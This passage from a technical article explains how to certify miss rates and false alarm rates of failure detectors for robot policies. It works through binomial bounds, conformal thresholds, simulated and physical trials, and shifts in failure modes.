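Materials engineers do a similar calculation. OneStopNDT (2026) describes a NASA study that asked whether some parts could do without inspection. It combined the probability that a flaw exists, the probability that inspection misses it and the probability that it then causes a failure. According to ASNT's *NASA Explores Data-Driven Approach to Risk-Informed NDE for Spaceflight Hardware*, the researchers found six crack-like indications in 33,630 inspections of bolt holes. They calculated a reliability of about 0.9996 even if nobody inspected the holes and every critical flaw led to failure.

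Where flaws are that rare, most of the safety comes from the low flaw rate. A detector with a certified 10% miss rate can reduce the rate of unannounced failures by a factor of ten at most. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* makes this point about commercial aircraft, for which US regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. One inspection that detects 90% of flaws contributes a factor of ten toward that target.

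An engineer who only needs the overall limit can certify it without estimating the failure rate. Every rollout then counts as a trial, and a rollout is a miss only if it fails without an alarm. By the same formula as before, 299 rollouts with no misses certify a 1% limit at 95% confidence, whether 5 or 50 of them failed. The same rollouts can also be used to set the threshold. If successes are given infinitely high scores, the umbrella algorithm works on all the rollouts together, and with 299 of them it sets the threshold at the lowest failure score.

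For this method, the mix of successes and failures has to match ordinary use, and the engineer has to fix the number of rollouts in advance. Luo and colleagues point out that the miss-rate guarantee, by contrast, doesn't depend on how common failures are in the data, so an engineer can collect failures on purpose, as long as they resemble those that occur in ordinary use.

If the engineer's 60 failures came from 1,200 ordinary rollouts, a 1% limit on unannounced failures would let the engineer set the threshold at the seventh-lowest failure score. In the example with means two standard deviations apart, this lowers the typical false alarm rate from 44% to about 21%, but the limit allows the detector to miss up to one failure in five.

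## Computer experiments that repeat the calibration many times

The engineer with the Panda arm sets one threshold from one set of 60 failures and never learns its true miss rate. On a computer, researchers can draw a new set of failures, set the threshold again, measure its miss rate on fresh data, and repeat the process a thousand times. The share of repetitions in which the miss rate exceeds the target estimates how often the guarantee fails. If the true share is 5%, a thousand repetitions will usually estimate it to within about 1.4 percentage points, but twenty are too few to reliably distinguish 5% from 15%.

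These experiments can't test the guarantee's assumption that the calibration and test failures are exchangeable, because both come from the same formula or from a random shuffle of the same recordings. The proofs already cover that case, so a correct program must meet the guarantee on average. The experiments are useful for measuring how cautious a method is and how many false alarms it causes. They can also test popular rules that have no proof.

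### Scores drawn from a known distribution

Tong and colleagues generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, split about evenly between the two classes, so each data set contains the equivalent of about 500 robot failures. The scores followed the two normal distributions from the earlier examples, with averages two standard deviations apart, and the limit on the more serious error was 5%. Because the distributions are known, the true miss rate of any threshold can be calculated from them.

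A common rule is to pick the threshold with the fewest false alarms among those that miss at most 5% of the failures in the data. In the simulation, only about half of the 1,000 thresholds chosen this way had a true miss rate of 5% or less. This matches the binomial formula, which gives a probability of about 55% that the true miss rate exceeds 5% when the rule allows 25 misses in 500 failures. With 500 failures, the umbrella algorithm allows only 16 misses. Its thresholds had a true miss rate of 5% or less in at least 95% of the simulated data sets.

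Tong and colleagues also tried five-fold cross-validation, which splits the failures into five parts, measures the miss rate on each and averages the results. About half of these thresholds also exceeded the limit. The score in this simulation needed no training, so averaging over five equal parts gives the miss rate on all the failures, which makes the rule the same as before. Cross-validation helps when a score fits its training data too closely, but it doesn't correct for a sample that happens to contain unusually easy failures.

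Many engineers instead read the threshold off an ROC curve measured on separate test data. Tong and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 training sets and 1,000 test sets, each test set containing about 500 failures. They chose the threshold at the 5% mark of each curve or just to its left. Every threshold had a miss rate of at most 5% on its test data, but about 30% of the thresholds had a true miss rate above 5%, which is six times the tolerated risk.

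In a toy problem from Farid and colleagues, a sensor reading and a hidden disturbance are each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The robot fails if their sum reaches a cutoff, and the predictor receives only the reading. At a cutoff of 1, failures make up 12.5% of cases, and the predictor with the fewest total errors never raises an alarm. It is right 87.5% of the time but misses every failure, so Farid and colleagues limit the miss rate separately.

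On this same problem, as described earlier, conformal predictors met a 5% target on average, but many individual predictors exceeded it. The error bars, which mark one standard deviation around the average, extended above 5%.

The same would happen with any robot, because the beta distribution of the true miss rate depends only on the rank and the number of failures. With a 5% target, the share of thresholds whose true miss rate exceeds the target rises from 38% with 19 failures to 43% with 59 and 46% with 199. The excess gets smaller with more failures, since the standard deviation of the true miss rate falls from 4.8 percentage points with 19 failures to 1.5 with 199.

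The distances in the nearest-neighbor method of Feldman and colleagues depend on each other, so no formula describes how much its miss rate varies, and simulation is the practical way to find out. They drew 30 failure points and 100 safe points from artificial two-dimensional distributions, set the threshold for a 10% target, and counted the misses among 1,000 new failure points. They did this 1,000 times, then did the same with 60 and 120 failures.

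The average miss rate fell between the limits that Feldman and colleagues had proved, 3.5% and 10% for 30 failures. With more failures, the distribution of miss rates moved closer to the 10% target, so the detectors could be less cautious than with 30. They describe the rates as generally close to the target, "without fluctuating wildly".

For comparison, a threshold at rank 3 of 30 held-out failures has an average miss rate of 9.7% with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points, and about one such threshold in seven has a true miss rate above 15%. The simulation covers only one artificial distribution, and Bian and Barber's theorem allows worse behavior on others.

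### Driving recordings and simulated grasps

Luo and colleagues tested their algorithm on recorded traffic, using an existing program, Trajectron++, to predict where other road users would go. The nuScenes data set has 952 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, and the data set from the ride-hailing company Lyft has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. Trajectories from the same scene resemble each other, so the researchers picked one at random from each scene. For each experiment, they randomly split the data into calibration and test sets 100 times. The nuScenes calibration sets contained 50 to 70 dangerous situations, and the Lyft ones contained about 50.

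Averaged over the 100 splits, the miss rate stayed within the proven limit at every setting and was within one or two percentage points of the chosen target. On nuScenes, the false alarm rate was well below 1%. Deleting safe examples from the calibration data, so that dangerous ones were overrepresented, made no real difference, as expected, because the algorithm uses only the dangerous ones.

These false alarm rates are unusually low, probably in part because the score predicts the distance between cars, which is also the quantity that defines danger in the experiment. Detectors for robot arms rarely have such a direct measurement. For example, a score that rises when a policy's internal activations look unusual is only loosely related to whether the robot gets a lid onto a pot.

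The simulated grasps from Dex-Net 4.0, a collection of attempts to pick up objects with a two-fingered gripper, are closer to the engineer's situation. Luo and colleagues calibrated on half of the attempts, tested on the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The average miss rates matched the 5% and 10% targets, with false alarm rates of 11% and 4% respectively.

Luo and colleagues then deliberately made the score worse by mixing in random numbers with a weight of one quarter, then one half, and finally replaced the score with random numbers entirely. The miss rate stayed within its limit each time, but false alarms increased. With only random numbers, the system raised an alarm on 90% to 95% of successful grasps, as the rank argument predicts. A team that reported only the miss rate could not tell the original detector from the random one.

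### How much the miss rate varies between splits

Luo and colleagues used the Lyft experiment to answer the objection that, under an average guarantee, misses might be concentrated in a few unlucky cases. For each of five targets, they calculated the variance of the miss rate over the 100 splits. The variance was 0.0014 at the 6% target and below 0.003 at all five. They concluded that the miss rates cluster around the target and that users need not worry much about correlated misses unless the test situations are themselves highly correlated.

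A variance of 0.0014 corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half of the 6% target. A miss rate of about 10% in a split was therefore only one standard deviation above the target.

Part of this variation comes from the test sets. Lyft's test set was as large as its calibration set, so it also held about 50 dangerous situations, and each miss changes the measured rate by about two percentage points. If every threshold had a true miss rate of exactly 6%, the measured rate would still have a variance of 0.06 × 0.94 / 50 = 0.0011, or a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The small test set could therefore explain about four fifths of the reported variance.

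Theory predicts that the true miss rate varies between thresholds, although on this evidence one could argue that the thresholds hardly differ and that Luo and colleagues are right. With 50 calibration failures and a 6% target, the threshold is at rank 3, and its true miss rate has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, about as large as the effect of the test set. The two variances add. The table compares the reported variation with both predictions.

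| Target miss rate | Reported standard deviation | Expected from the test set alone | Expected from test set and calibration together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points | 2.7 points |
| 4% | 4.4 points | 2.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 6% | 3.7 points | 3.4 points | 4.6 points |
| 8% | 4.8 points | 3.8 points | 5.3 points |
| 10% | 4.9 points | 4.2 points | 5.9 points |

The reported variation is larger than the value in the last column for the two lowest targets and smaller for the other three. It should increase steadily with the target, but it drops between 4% and 6%, so the estimates are rough. "About 50" may also mean somewhat more than 50, which would lower both predictions. The measurements fit the theory about as well as 100 overlapping splits allow, and they are not evidence that thresholds from 50 failures vary less than the beta distribution implies.

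For a company that uses one threshold on many situations, the variation in true miss rate between thresholds matters most, as in the earlier example with 19 failures. With 50 calibration failures and a 6% target, there is an 11% chance that the true miss rate is above 10%. An experiment with 50 test situations per split can't show this variation, because chance differences in the test set obscure it.

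The experiment also can't measure the effect of correlation between situations. Luo and colleagues chose one trajectory per scene to avoid it. In a real fleet, a hundred cars may drive through the same snowstorm, and the prediction program may make the same mistake for all of them.

### Quadcopters with a few dozen unsafe flights

Feldman and colleagues tested their nearest-neighbor detector on a simulated quadcopter, a small four-rotor drone, that had to reach a goal in a room with four obstacles. Its controller did not know about the obstacles, so it crashed in 52% of flights. In each of 20 repetitions, the researchers collected new flights until they had 25 crashes, set the threshold, and counted how many of 500 further flights ended in a crash without an alarm.

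The theory limits that share to the target miss rate times the crash rate, for example 20% × 52% ≈ 10% of all flights. The measured share stayed within the limit for all possible targets, from 1 in 26 to 25 in 26. The limit held whether the score used closeness to past crashes, distance from past safe flights, or both. The combined score raised the fewest false alarms. Distance from safe flights alone worked poorly, because a new flight may start far from every recorded one without being in danger.

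The experiment also tests whether reusing all the failures, as the nearest-neighbor method does, is better than splitting them between training and calibration. Feldman and colleagues trained random forests, support vector machines and neural networks on 15 of the 25 crashes and calibrated them on the other ten. The nearest-neighbor detector separated safe from unsafe flights better than all of these except one random forest, which performed about as well. That forest gave equal total weight to crashes and safe flights during training. So with 25 failures, a simple score that uses every one for calibration can compete with standard machine learning. Feldman and colleagues don't expect this to hold in general, and larger data sets would probably favor the more flexible models.

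In their other experiment, which used camera images, a neural network steered a simulated quadcopter through a gate in a photorealistic copy of a real room. One of the researchers watched replays of 200 flights and stopped 45 of them when the drone seemed unlikely to make it through. The detector worked on small color images, compressed to 400 numbers in four different ways. Each of 20 random splits used 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights for calibration and the remaining 15 unsafe and 55 safe flights for testing.

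The average miss rate was below the target for all four kinds of compression. The two versions of principal component analysis, a simple technique, gave the fewest false alarms. A neural network trained on the safe flights and a large pretrained image model both gave more, so more elaborate compression didn't help with so little data.

These 20 splits are weaker evidence than they appear. Each has only 15 unsafe test flights, so a single miss changes its miss rate by 6.7 percentage points, and all of them reuse the same 45 unsafe flights. Shuffling makes the calibration and test flights exchangeable however the researchers obtained them, so the guarantee would hold on average even if the 45 flights were unrepresentative. The result confirms that the method works on image data with a tolerable false alarm rate. Measuring how often a single detector exceeds its target miss rate would take many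 more flights.

### VLA-TuG: limiting misses and false alarms together

Podolinsky and colleagues ran the most demanding of these experiments, with a high-confidence guarantee on both error rates. Their detector, VLA-TuG, monitors vision-language-action models. At every planning step, it averages the model's internal activations separately for each of the two camera images and for the instruction, then joins the three averages into a list of 6,144 numbers. A small recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, takes this list and outputs the score and a predicted failure mode.

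VLA-TuG learns only from the steps up to the moment of failure, whereas SAFE labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure. VLA-TuG leaves out the later steps because they show what a failed attempt looks like, not what leads to one. In simulation on the LIBERO-X benchmark, labeling the steps in other ways reduced early detection by 24% to 50% on average.

The calibration experiment used 218 LIBERO-X tasks, on which the model GR00T-N1.7 failed in 1,258 of 2,180 episodes (58%). Podolinsky and colleagues made 14 runs, each of which held out some tasks entirely to test the detector on unfamiliar ones. They split the episodes from the remaining, familiar tasks into 65% for training, 15% for choosing the best version of the network, 10% for calibration, and 10% for testing. Each calibration set had 92 to 120 failures and 66 to 90 successes. The team left out a second simulated benchmark and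 its physical robot because those had too few failures or successes for calibration.

The tolerated risk of 10% covered both limits together, and late alarms counted as misses. The thresholds came from Learn then Test, with exact binomial p-values for both errors. For each of seven limits on the false alarm rate, from 10% to 50%, the researchers searched for the highest early detection rate that the method could certify in at least half of the 14 runs. These rates ranged from 15% to 65%, which correspond to miss rate limits from 85% to 35%. The table shows five of the seven settings. Its last two columns are averages over the certified runs, measured on test episodes from familiar tasks.

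| Limit on false alarms | Certified limit on misses | Runs certified | Measured false alarm rate | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 85% | 7 of 14 | 5% | 61% |
| 20% | 65% | 7 of 14 | 10% | 42% |
| 30% | 55% | 7 of 14 | 15% | 32% |
| 50% | 35% | 10 of 14 | 31% | 16% |

On familiar tasks, both limits held in every certified run. The 4 to 7 refusals mentioned earlier don't include the strictest setting, a 10% limit on false alarms, where the method returned no threshold in any run.

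The best certified miss rate, 35%, is far above the engineer's 10%, even though these calibration sets had up to twice as many failures as the engineer's. The problem is that VLA-TuG's scores don't separate failures from successes well enough before the failure happens. On familiar tasks, it caught about two thirds of failures in time, averaged over false alarm rates from 0% to 40%. The number of failures was not the problem, because with 92 failures and the same 10% risk, the umbrella algorithm could certify a 10% miss rate at rank 6 if false alarms didn't matter.

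The way the method searches for a threshold also makes it harder to certify one. Because the thresholds have no natural testing order when both misses and false alarms count, Podolinsky and colleagues started 40 separate searches at different points on a grid of 181 thresholds and gave each search a fortieth of the tolerated risk, or 0.25%. With 78 calibration successes, the middle of their range, a threshold could pass the 20% limit on false alarms only if it caused at most six, and the 10% limit only if it caused none. Each search also stops at the first threshold that fails, so it can overlook a narrow range of good thresholds between two starting points.

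The simpler method described earlier, which fixes one rank among the failures and another among the successes, would probably certify more. If it allowed a 5% risk for each error, it would permit nine false alarms among 78 successes at the 20% limit instead of six. Podolinsky and colleagues could have used this method because they had only one threshold to set.

Both limits held in every certified run, which is encouraging but weak evidence about the 10% risk. By the same formula that applies to zero misses in seven failures, seven runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 35%, and ten such runs are compatible with a rate of up to 26%. The runs are also not independent, because they draw on the same 2,180 episodes. The size of the margins is better evidence. In the settings in the table, the measured false alarm rates were about a third to two thirds of their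 limits, and the measured miss rates were 19 to 24 percentage points below theirs, so violations would have been surprising.

The guarantee limits the probability of returning a bad threshold to 10% across all runs, including those that return nothing. If half of the runs return nothing, up to 20% of the certificates issued could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The wide margins suggest that the real share here is much lower. But an engineer who receives a certificate after several runs without one should not assume that it is 90% certain.

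Podolinsky and colleagues compared this with ordinary conformal calibration on successes, using the highest score of each successful rollout. That method always returned a threshold, but it met its false alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks. They see a risk of "a false sense of safety" in this. Conformal calibration guarantees only that the false alarm rate stays within the target on average, and with a 20% target the average was 19.2%. For 78 successes, theory predicts that about 60% of thresholds meet that target, and 57% did. The method therefore worked as designed, but the criticism is fair for a user who has one calibration set and treats the average as a limit.

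In the same comparison, the stronger guarantee lowered the share of failures caught in time. At the 20% setting, the conformal thresholds caught 73%, averaged over all 14 runs, and the certified thresholds caught 58%, averaged over the seven runs that had a certified threshold.

With limits on both error rates, Podolinsky and colleagues can also put a lower limit on the share of alarms that are genuine. If a share π of rollouts fail, the detector catches at least a share β of those failures, and it raises false alarms on at most a share α of successes, then the share of genuine alarms is at least

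πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

A false alarm rate of at most 20% and an early detection rate of at least 35% guarantee that at least 71% of alarms are genuine. The measured share on familiar tasks was 90%. The guaranteed share is this high mainly because the model failed in more than half of its attempts. For a policy that fails in 5% of rollouts, the same two certified rates would guarantee only that at least 8% of alarms are genuine.

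## What small counts from robot trials establish

A trial on a physical robot usually produces one set of failures, often fewer than a dozen, whereas a computer can repeat a calibration a thousand times. If the detector catches all nine failures in a trial, its observed miss rate is 0%, but the exact binomial bound still allows a true miss rate of up to 28%.

The limits below come from applying that bound to each trial's published counts at 95% confidence, and the papers do not report them. The calculations assume that the failures in each trial are independent draws and that the detector was fixed beforehand, which is generous in several cases.

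### A limit from thousands of simulated environments

Farid and colleagues proved limits on misses and false alarms in simulation, where failures do no damage, and then tested their detectors in 120 physical trials. Some detectors monitored a small drone avoiding obstacles, and others monitored a Franka Panda arm, the same model as the engineer's, lifting mugs.

Their method, PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), can train a detector and certify it on the same data, which the exact binomial bound does not allow. It trains a probability distribution over neural networks instead of a single network, and draws one at random for use. The researchers choose a starting distribution, the prior, before looking at the data, and training shifts it to a new one, the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ,

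true error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N),

where N is the number of environments and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved the distribution. The errors are averages over the networks one might draw. The inequality holds for every posterior at once, so it stays valid after training. Memorizing the data would push the posterior far from the prior, and the large KL would make the limit useless.

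The method needs a lot of data. With δ at 5%, the square-root term adds at least 2 percentage points to the bound for 10,000 environments and at least 22 points for 60, even if training leaves the prior unchanged.

"Error" here means the share of all rollouts that end in a miss or a false alarm. To put an upper bound on the miss rate alone, Farid and colleagues count only the misses and divide by the share of environments in which the policy fails. They don't know that share exactly, so they use a lower bound on it, which makes the bound on the miss rate looser when failures are rare. They note that the information depends on the number of failures seen, not the total number of rollouts.

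The drone experiment used 10,000 simulated environments to train the prior, another 10,000 to train the posterior and 20,000 more to measure the result. The measured miss and false-alarm rates closely follow their limits, which are plotted as curves. With obstacles placed at random, the limit on total error was 12.8% and the measured rate was 10.1%. When some obstacles were hidden behind others, the limit was 15.4% and the measured rate was 12.5%. With 20,000 test environments, the exact binomial bound would have come within half a percentage point of the measured rate, so holding out test data gives a tighter bound when data are this easy to generate.

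### Thirty-four physical failures

The physical drone takes about half a second to stop, and its detector receives 20 depth images per second, so the detector has to predict a collision ten images ahead to prevent it. The team flew 15 trials with randomly placed obstacles and 15 with hidden ones. Whenever an alarm stopped the drone, they flew the course again without the detector to see whether the drone would have crashed.

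The detector caught both failures in the flights with random obstacles and all nine in the flights with hidden obstacles. The upper limits on its miss rate are 78% and 28%, respectively. With hidden obstacles, it also raised false alarms on two of the six flights that would have succeeded.

For the arm, the team tested three versions of the grasping policy, saved at different points in training, with 30 trials each. The detector caught all 4 failures of the best version and 6 of 7 for the middle one. Both counts give an upper limit of about 52% on the miss rate, so catching all four failures certifies no lower a miss rate than catching six of seven. For the weakest version, the printed fractions add up to only 20 of the 30 trials. They would add up to 30 if the printed 1 for failures caught is a misprint for 11, which would make the count 11 of 12 and the limit 34%.

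Pooling all five settings gives 32 of 34 failures caught and an upper limit of 17% on the miss rate. That limit applies to an average over different policies, each with its own detector, so it doesn't certify any one detector. The grasping trials are also not fully independent. The team divided 18 mugs into six sets and ran five trials with each, so one oddly shaped mug could affect several trials. They also drew a new network from the posterior for the trials, so the counts describe the average detector rather than a particular one.

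The much tighter limits from simulation apply to the physical robots only if the simulated and real environments come from the same distribution. To help them match, the team replayed the real drone's recorded movements in simulation. During the physical flights, they computed the depth images from obstacle positions measured by motion capture, so the drone trials did not test a real camera.

The arm did use a real camera, and with the middle policy the detector made 4 errors in 30 trials, or 13.3%, slightly above the simulated limit of 13.0%. Farid and colleagues suggest that the small number of trials or differences between real and simulated images could explain this. The small number of trials is enough to explain it, because a detector with a true error rate of exactly 13.0% would make four or more errors in 56% of such experiments. But with so few trials, a serious mismatch could also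 go unnoticed. If the drone's detector missed 20% of failures among hidden obstacles, it would still have a 13% chance of catching all nine.

### A surgical robot and provoked failures

The largest count from physical trials comes from *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. Its detector, FoMo-FD, monitors a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. The detector learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image should change after each command, and its score rises when the real image differs from its prediction. The threshold is set from 19 successes per task.

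The robot trials covered two physical tasks, pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt (a small tube), with ten failures for each of eight failure modes. With a camera at the instrument's wrist, the detector caught 39 of 40 failures on the tissue task and 37 of 40 on the shunt task. The combined result, 76 of 80, gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 11.1% on the miss rate, but only for a mix in which all eight modes are equally common. For a single mode, ten failures give a limit of 25.9% if the detector catches them all, and 50.7% for the mode in which it caught 8.

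The detector did worse with a fixed camera than with the wrist camera, catching only 63 of the 80 failures. An engineer who picks the better camera after seeing both counts should divide δ by two, which raises the 11.1% bound to 12.3%.

The researchers caused most of these failures. The policy succeeded in all 20 undisturbed attempts at the tissue task, so they had to provoke every failure there, for example by forcing the gripper open or holding the tissue in place. Of the eight physical failure modes, only shunt misalignment arose naturally, and the detector caught 8 of those 10 failures. Over all 320 test failures, including those in simulation, the wrist-camera detector missed 3 of 230 provoked failures and 11 of 90 natural ones, which gives upper limits on the miss rate of 3.3% and 19.4%. The two groups contain different failure modes, so the comparison doesn't show that provoking a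 given failure makes it easier to detect. But a certificate based on provoked failures could be far too optimistic for natural ones.

The standard for "caught" is also lenient. A failure counts as caught if an alarm sounded any time between its start and the end of the rollout, and the average delay was about one second.

### A large count in simulation

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also found natural failures harder to catch. Its detector predicts what the robot's camera should show while the robot carries out its planned movements. When the images differ too much from the prediction, an alarm makes the policy replan. In tests done only in simulation, the detector caught in time 77.9% of the failures that followed deliberate disturbances, but only 70.4% of 186 natural ones. A catch counted as in time if the new plan took effect before the last moment at which the task could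 still succeed. For natural failures, two annotators who could not see the detector's output marked that moment.

The 70.4% corresponds to 131 of 186 failures detected, a miss rate of 29.6% with an upper limit of 35.6%. The limit is only six points above the observed rate because the sample is large, but the detector still misses too many failures to meet a 10% target.

The upper limit on the miss rate also depends on which failures count. In 139 of the 186 failures, enough of the old plan remained for a repair to be plausible. The detector caught 78.4% of these, which lowers the limit to 28.1%. That limit is the relevant one for judging how well replanning can work, but anyone who has to answer for every failure needs the 35.6% limit for all 186. Liu and colleagues set their threshold from successful trials and state that their guarantee does not cover missed failures.

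### Choosing a threshold from 20 failures

*CoreSense* (Li, 2026) uses labeled failures to set the confidence threshold for a system that decides whether a robot may proceed. A miss means that the system lets an abnormal episode go ahead. In one experiment, a commercial AI model looked at still images from recordings of physical robots and stated how confident it was that all was well. Using 20 abnormal and 20 normal episodes, Li chose the lowest of 11 candidate thresholds that let through at most one abnormal episode (5%).

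One miss in 20 failures gives an upper limit of 21.6% on the miss rate. A detector with a true miss rate of 10% would miss at most one of 20 failures 39% of the time. Li fixed the permitted number of misses in advance, so the rule is effectively the umbrella algorithm at rank 2 of 20, and the 21.6% limit holds without a correction for the 11 candidates.

The chosen threshold let through none of the 20 abnormal episodes, and none of 20 new ones. Because the threshold was fixed before it was tested on the new episodes, they give an upper limit of 13.9% on its miss rate. But the system blocked every normal episode too, 20 in each set. A looser threshold, which Li had fixed without calibration, let through 8 of the 20 new normal episodes and 6 of the 20 new abnormal ones, which gives an upper limit of 50.8% on its miss rate.

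The table puts the counts together. It also includes the stove task mentioned at the start.

| Trial | Setting | Failures caught | Observed miss rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | physical | 2 of 2 | 0% | 77.6% |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | physical | 9 of 9 | 0% | 28.3% |
| Mugs, best policy | physical | 4 of 4 | 0% | 52.7% |
| Mugs, middle policy | physical | 6 of 7 | 14.3% | 52.1% |
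| Mugs, weakest policy | physical | 11 of 12 (corrected) | 8.3% | 33.9% |
| Stove task | physical | 8 of 11 | 27.3% | 56.4% |
| Surgical robot, tissue | physical | 39 of 40 | 2.5% | 11.3% |
| Surgical robot, shunt | physical | 37 of 40 | 7.5% | 18.3% |
| CoreSense, chosen threshold | recordings | 20 of 20 | 0% | 13.9% |
| CheckVLA, natural failures | simulated | 131 of 186 | 29.6% | 35.6% |

No trial in the table certifies a 10% miss rate. The tissue task comes closest, and it would have passed with 40 of 40.

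### Too few successes

Podolinsky and colleagues recorded more failures than successes on their physical robot, a Kinova Gen3 arm tested on eight tabletop tasks such as closing a drawer or putting a toy mushroom on a plate. The policy failed in 254 of 399 rollouts. If those failures had not been used for training, they could have certified a miss rate of at most 10% even if the detector had missed 17 of them.

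Podolinsky and colleagues also wanted to limit false alarms. They held out one task and split the other rollouts into training, calibration and test sets, which left only 12 to 14 successes for calibration in each run. Their method tests each threshold at a significance level of 0.25%, and certifying a 20% false alarm rate at that level takes at least 27 successes, even if none sets off an alarm. The simpler method of fixing one rank among the failures and another among the successes would need at least 14 successes.

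Their smaller simulated benchmark had too few failures. One policy failed in 110 of 500 episodes and the other in 169 of 500, even though they blocked part of the camera's view in half of the episodes to make the tasks harder. The same division would have left roughly 8 or 12 failures per run for calibration. At the 0.25% level, a detector that caught all 12 could be certified only to have a miss rate of at most 39%.

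### What a physical robot adds

The mix of failure types can differ between simulation and physical trials. On Podolinsky and colleagues' large simulated benchmark, the robot handled the wrong object in 37% of failures and failed to grasp in 9%. On the physical arm, it handled the wrong object in only 1% of failures and failed to grasp in 57%. The tasks also differed, so the simulator is not the only cause. A detector that missed 30% of failed grasps and 5% of other failures would miss 7% of the simulated failures and 19% of the physical ones.

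VLA-TuG also performed worse on the physical arm. On familiar tasks, it caught 48% of failures in time, compared with about two thirds on the large simulated benchmark, using the same average. Part of the gap may come from training, since the physical data set had less than a fifth as many rollouts. A physical trial can't separate this from other causes, but it does show a drop that would not appear in a certificate based on simulation.

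### Detection rates without counts

If a detector catches every failure in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 78% with two failures and 14% with 20. The limit can't be calculated without the number of failures. For example, Li reports that a detector trained on recordings from a UR3 robot arm missed 0% of the episodes that required a protective stop, but does not give the number of those episodes. The limit would be 63% with three episodes and 1% with 300.

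Combined scores give even less information about the miss rate. In its main text, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* reports a balanced accuracy of 0.73 for three tasks on a physical arm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm. A detector that misses 4% of failures and raises false alarms on 50% of successes scores 0.73, and so does one that misses 44% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successes.

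If a paper publishes the number of failures next to the detection rate, readers can work out how many failures the detector caught. For the natural failures in simulation, the rate was 70.4% of 186, so the detector must have caught 131.

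## When deployment failures differ from the labeled ones

A certified limit on the miss rate applies to later failures only if they resemble the labeled ones. Suppose the engineer has certified a miss rate of at most 5%, but 10% of the arm's failures in use are of a new kind that the detector never catches. The miss rate can then reach 14.5%, and the labeled failures would not have revealed the problem.

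### What has to match

The failure rate can change without affecting the limit, because the threshold depends only on the scores of failures. Luo and colleagues confirmed this on driving data. If the arm fails in 5% of rollouts in the lab and 15% in a warehouse, the limit still holds, provided that failures have the same distribution of scores in both places.

A change in the failure rate doesn't by itself invalidate the certified miss rate, but it is a good reason to suspect that the kinds of failures have changed too, because a failure rate seldom triples without a new cause. Suppose the lab's failures continue at 5% in the warehouse and the warehouse lighting adds another 10 points. Two thirds of the warehouse failures then come from the lighting, and none of the 60 labeled failures do. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists changing surroundings,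 operators' behavior, hardware wear and sensor drift as causes of such shifts in long deployments.

Differences between deployment failures and labeled ones matter only if they affect the detector's score. If a drone's detector uses only position, it makes no difference whether the drone now hits the same obstacles at a higher speed. Feldman and colleagues make their detector more robust by discarding information, which can never make old and new failures easier to tell apart. But discarding too much also removes the difference between failures and successes, which increases false alarms.

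### A failure mode that the detector never catches

Let q be the share of deployment failures that belong to a new mode. If the detector misses all of those and at most a share α of the rest, its miss rate is at most

(1 − q)α + q.

| Share of failures in the new mode | Certified limit 5% | Certified limit 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.9% | 11.8% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 28.0% |

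New failure modes can appear just because the tasks change. Podolinsky and colleagues recorded 254 failures on their physical arm, and in none of them did the robot put the right object in the wrong place or press a button without effect. These two modes made up 14% of failures on their large simulated benchmark, which had different tasks. A detector calibrated to a 10% miss rate on the physical arm's failures could miss about 22% of failures on tasks like the simulated ones if it missed every failure in the two new modes and still caught 90% of the others.

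The formula describes the worst case, and some detectors will catch some of the failures in a new mode. A detector trained only on successes may flag anything unusual, including harmless changes such as a new background color. A detector trained on particular failures is less likely to react to others. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a simple monitor on the internal activations of a vision-language-action model while a black rectangle blocked part of the camera image. On those failures, the monitor ranked a moment shortly before the failure above another moment from a failed rollout 97% of the time. When they shifted the image instead of blocking it, this fell to 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The 97% is inflated because training and testing used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed.

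### Estimating the share of unseen modes

The Good–Turing method gives a rough estimate of q by dividing the number of modes that appear exactly once among the labeled failures by the total number of labeled failures. If three modes appear exactly once among the engineer's 60 failures, the estimate is 3/60, or 5%. With a 10% limit on the known modes, the miss rate could then be 14.5%. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

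This works because, if the failures are exchangeable, any one of the 60 can be treated as a new failure arriving after the other 59. Its mode is missing from those 59 exactly when that mode appears once among the 60. The average share of failures whose mode appears once therefore equals the probability that a new failure, arriving after 59 others, has an unseen mode.

The estimate is right on average but noisy for small samples. One more failure mode that appears only once changes it by 1.7 percentage points with 60 labeled failures and by 10 points with 10. The estimate can also be zero when modes are missing, since a mode that causes 3% of failures has a 16% chance of not appearing among 60.

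The engineer can list the failure modes among the first 30 failures, then count how many of the next 30 have a mode that isn't on the list. If none do, the exact binomial bound gives 95% confidence that at most 9.5% of failures have unlisted modes. This holds however many rare modes there are, as long as the engineer writes the list before looking at the second group.

Both methods depend on how finely the engineer divides the modes. If "dropped marker" and "dropped lid" count separately, more modes will appear only once. Neither method works for failures produced on purpose. For the surgical robot described earlier, the researchers collected ten failures for each of eight modes, so no mode appeared just once and the Good–Turing estimate would be zero. Both methods also estimate unseen modes only for the conditions under which the labeled failures were collected. All 254 failures on the physical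 arm fell into modes that occurred at least three times, so the estimate there is zero, which does not reflect the 14% that appears with other tasks.

### How far a shift can raise the miss rate

Feldman and colleagues bound the effect of any shift by its *total variation distance*, d. This is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of failures. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

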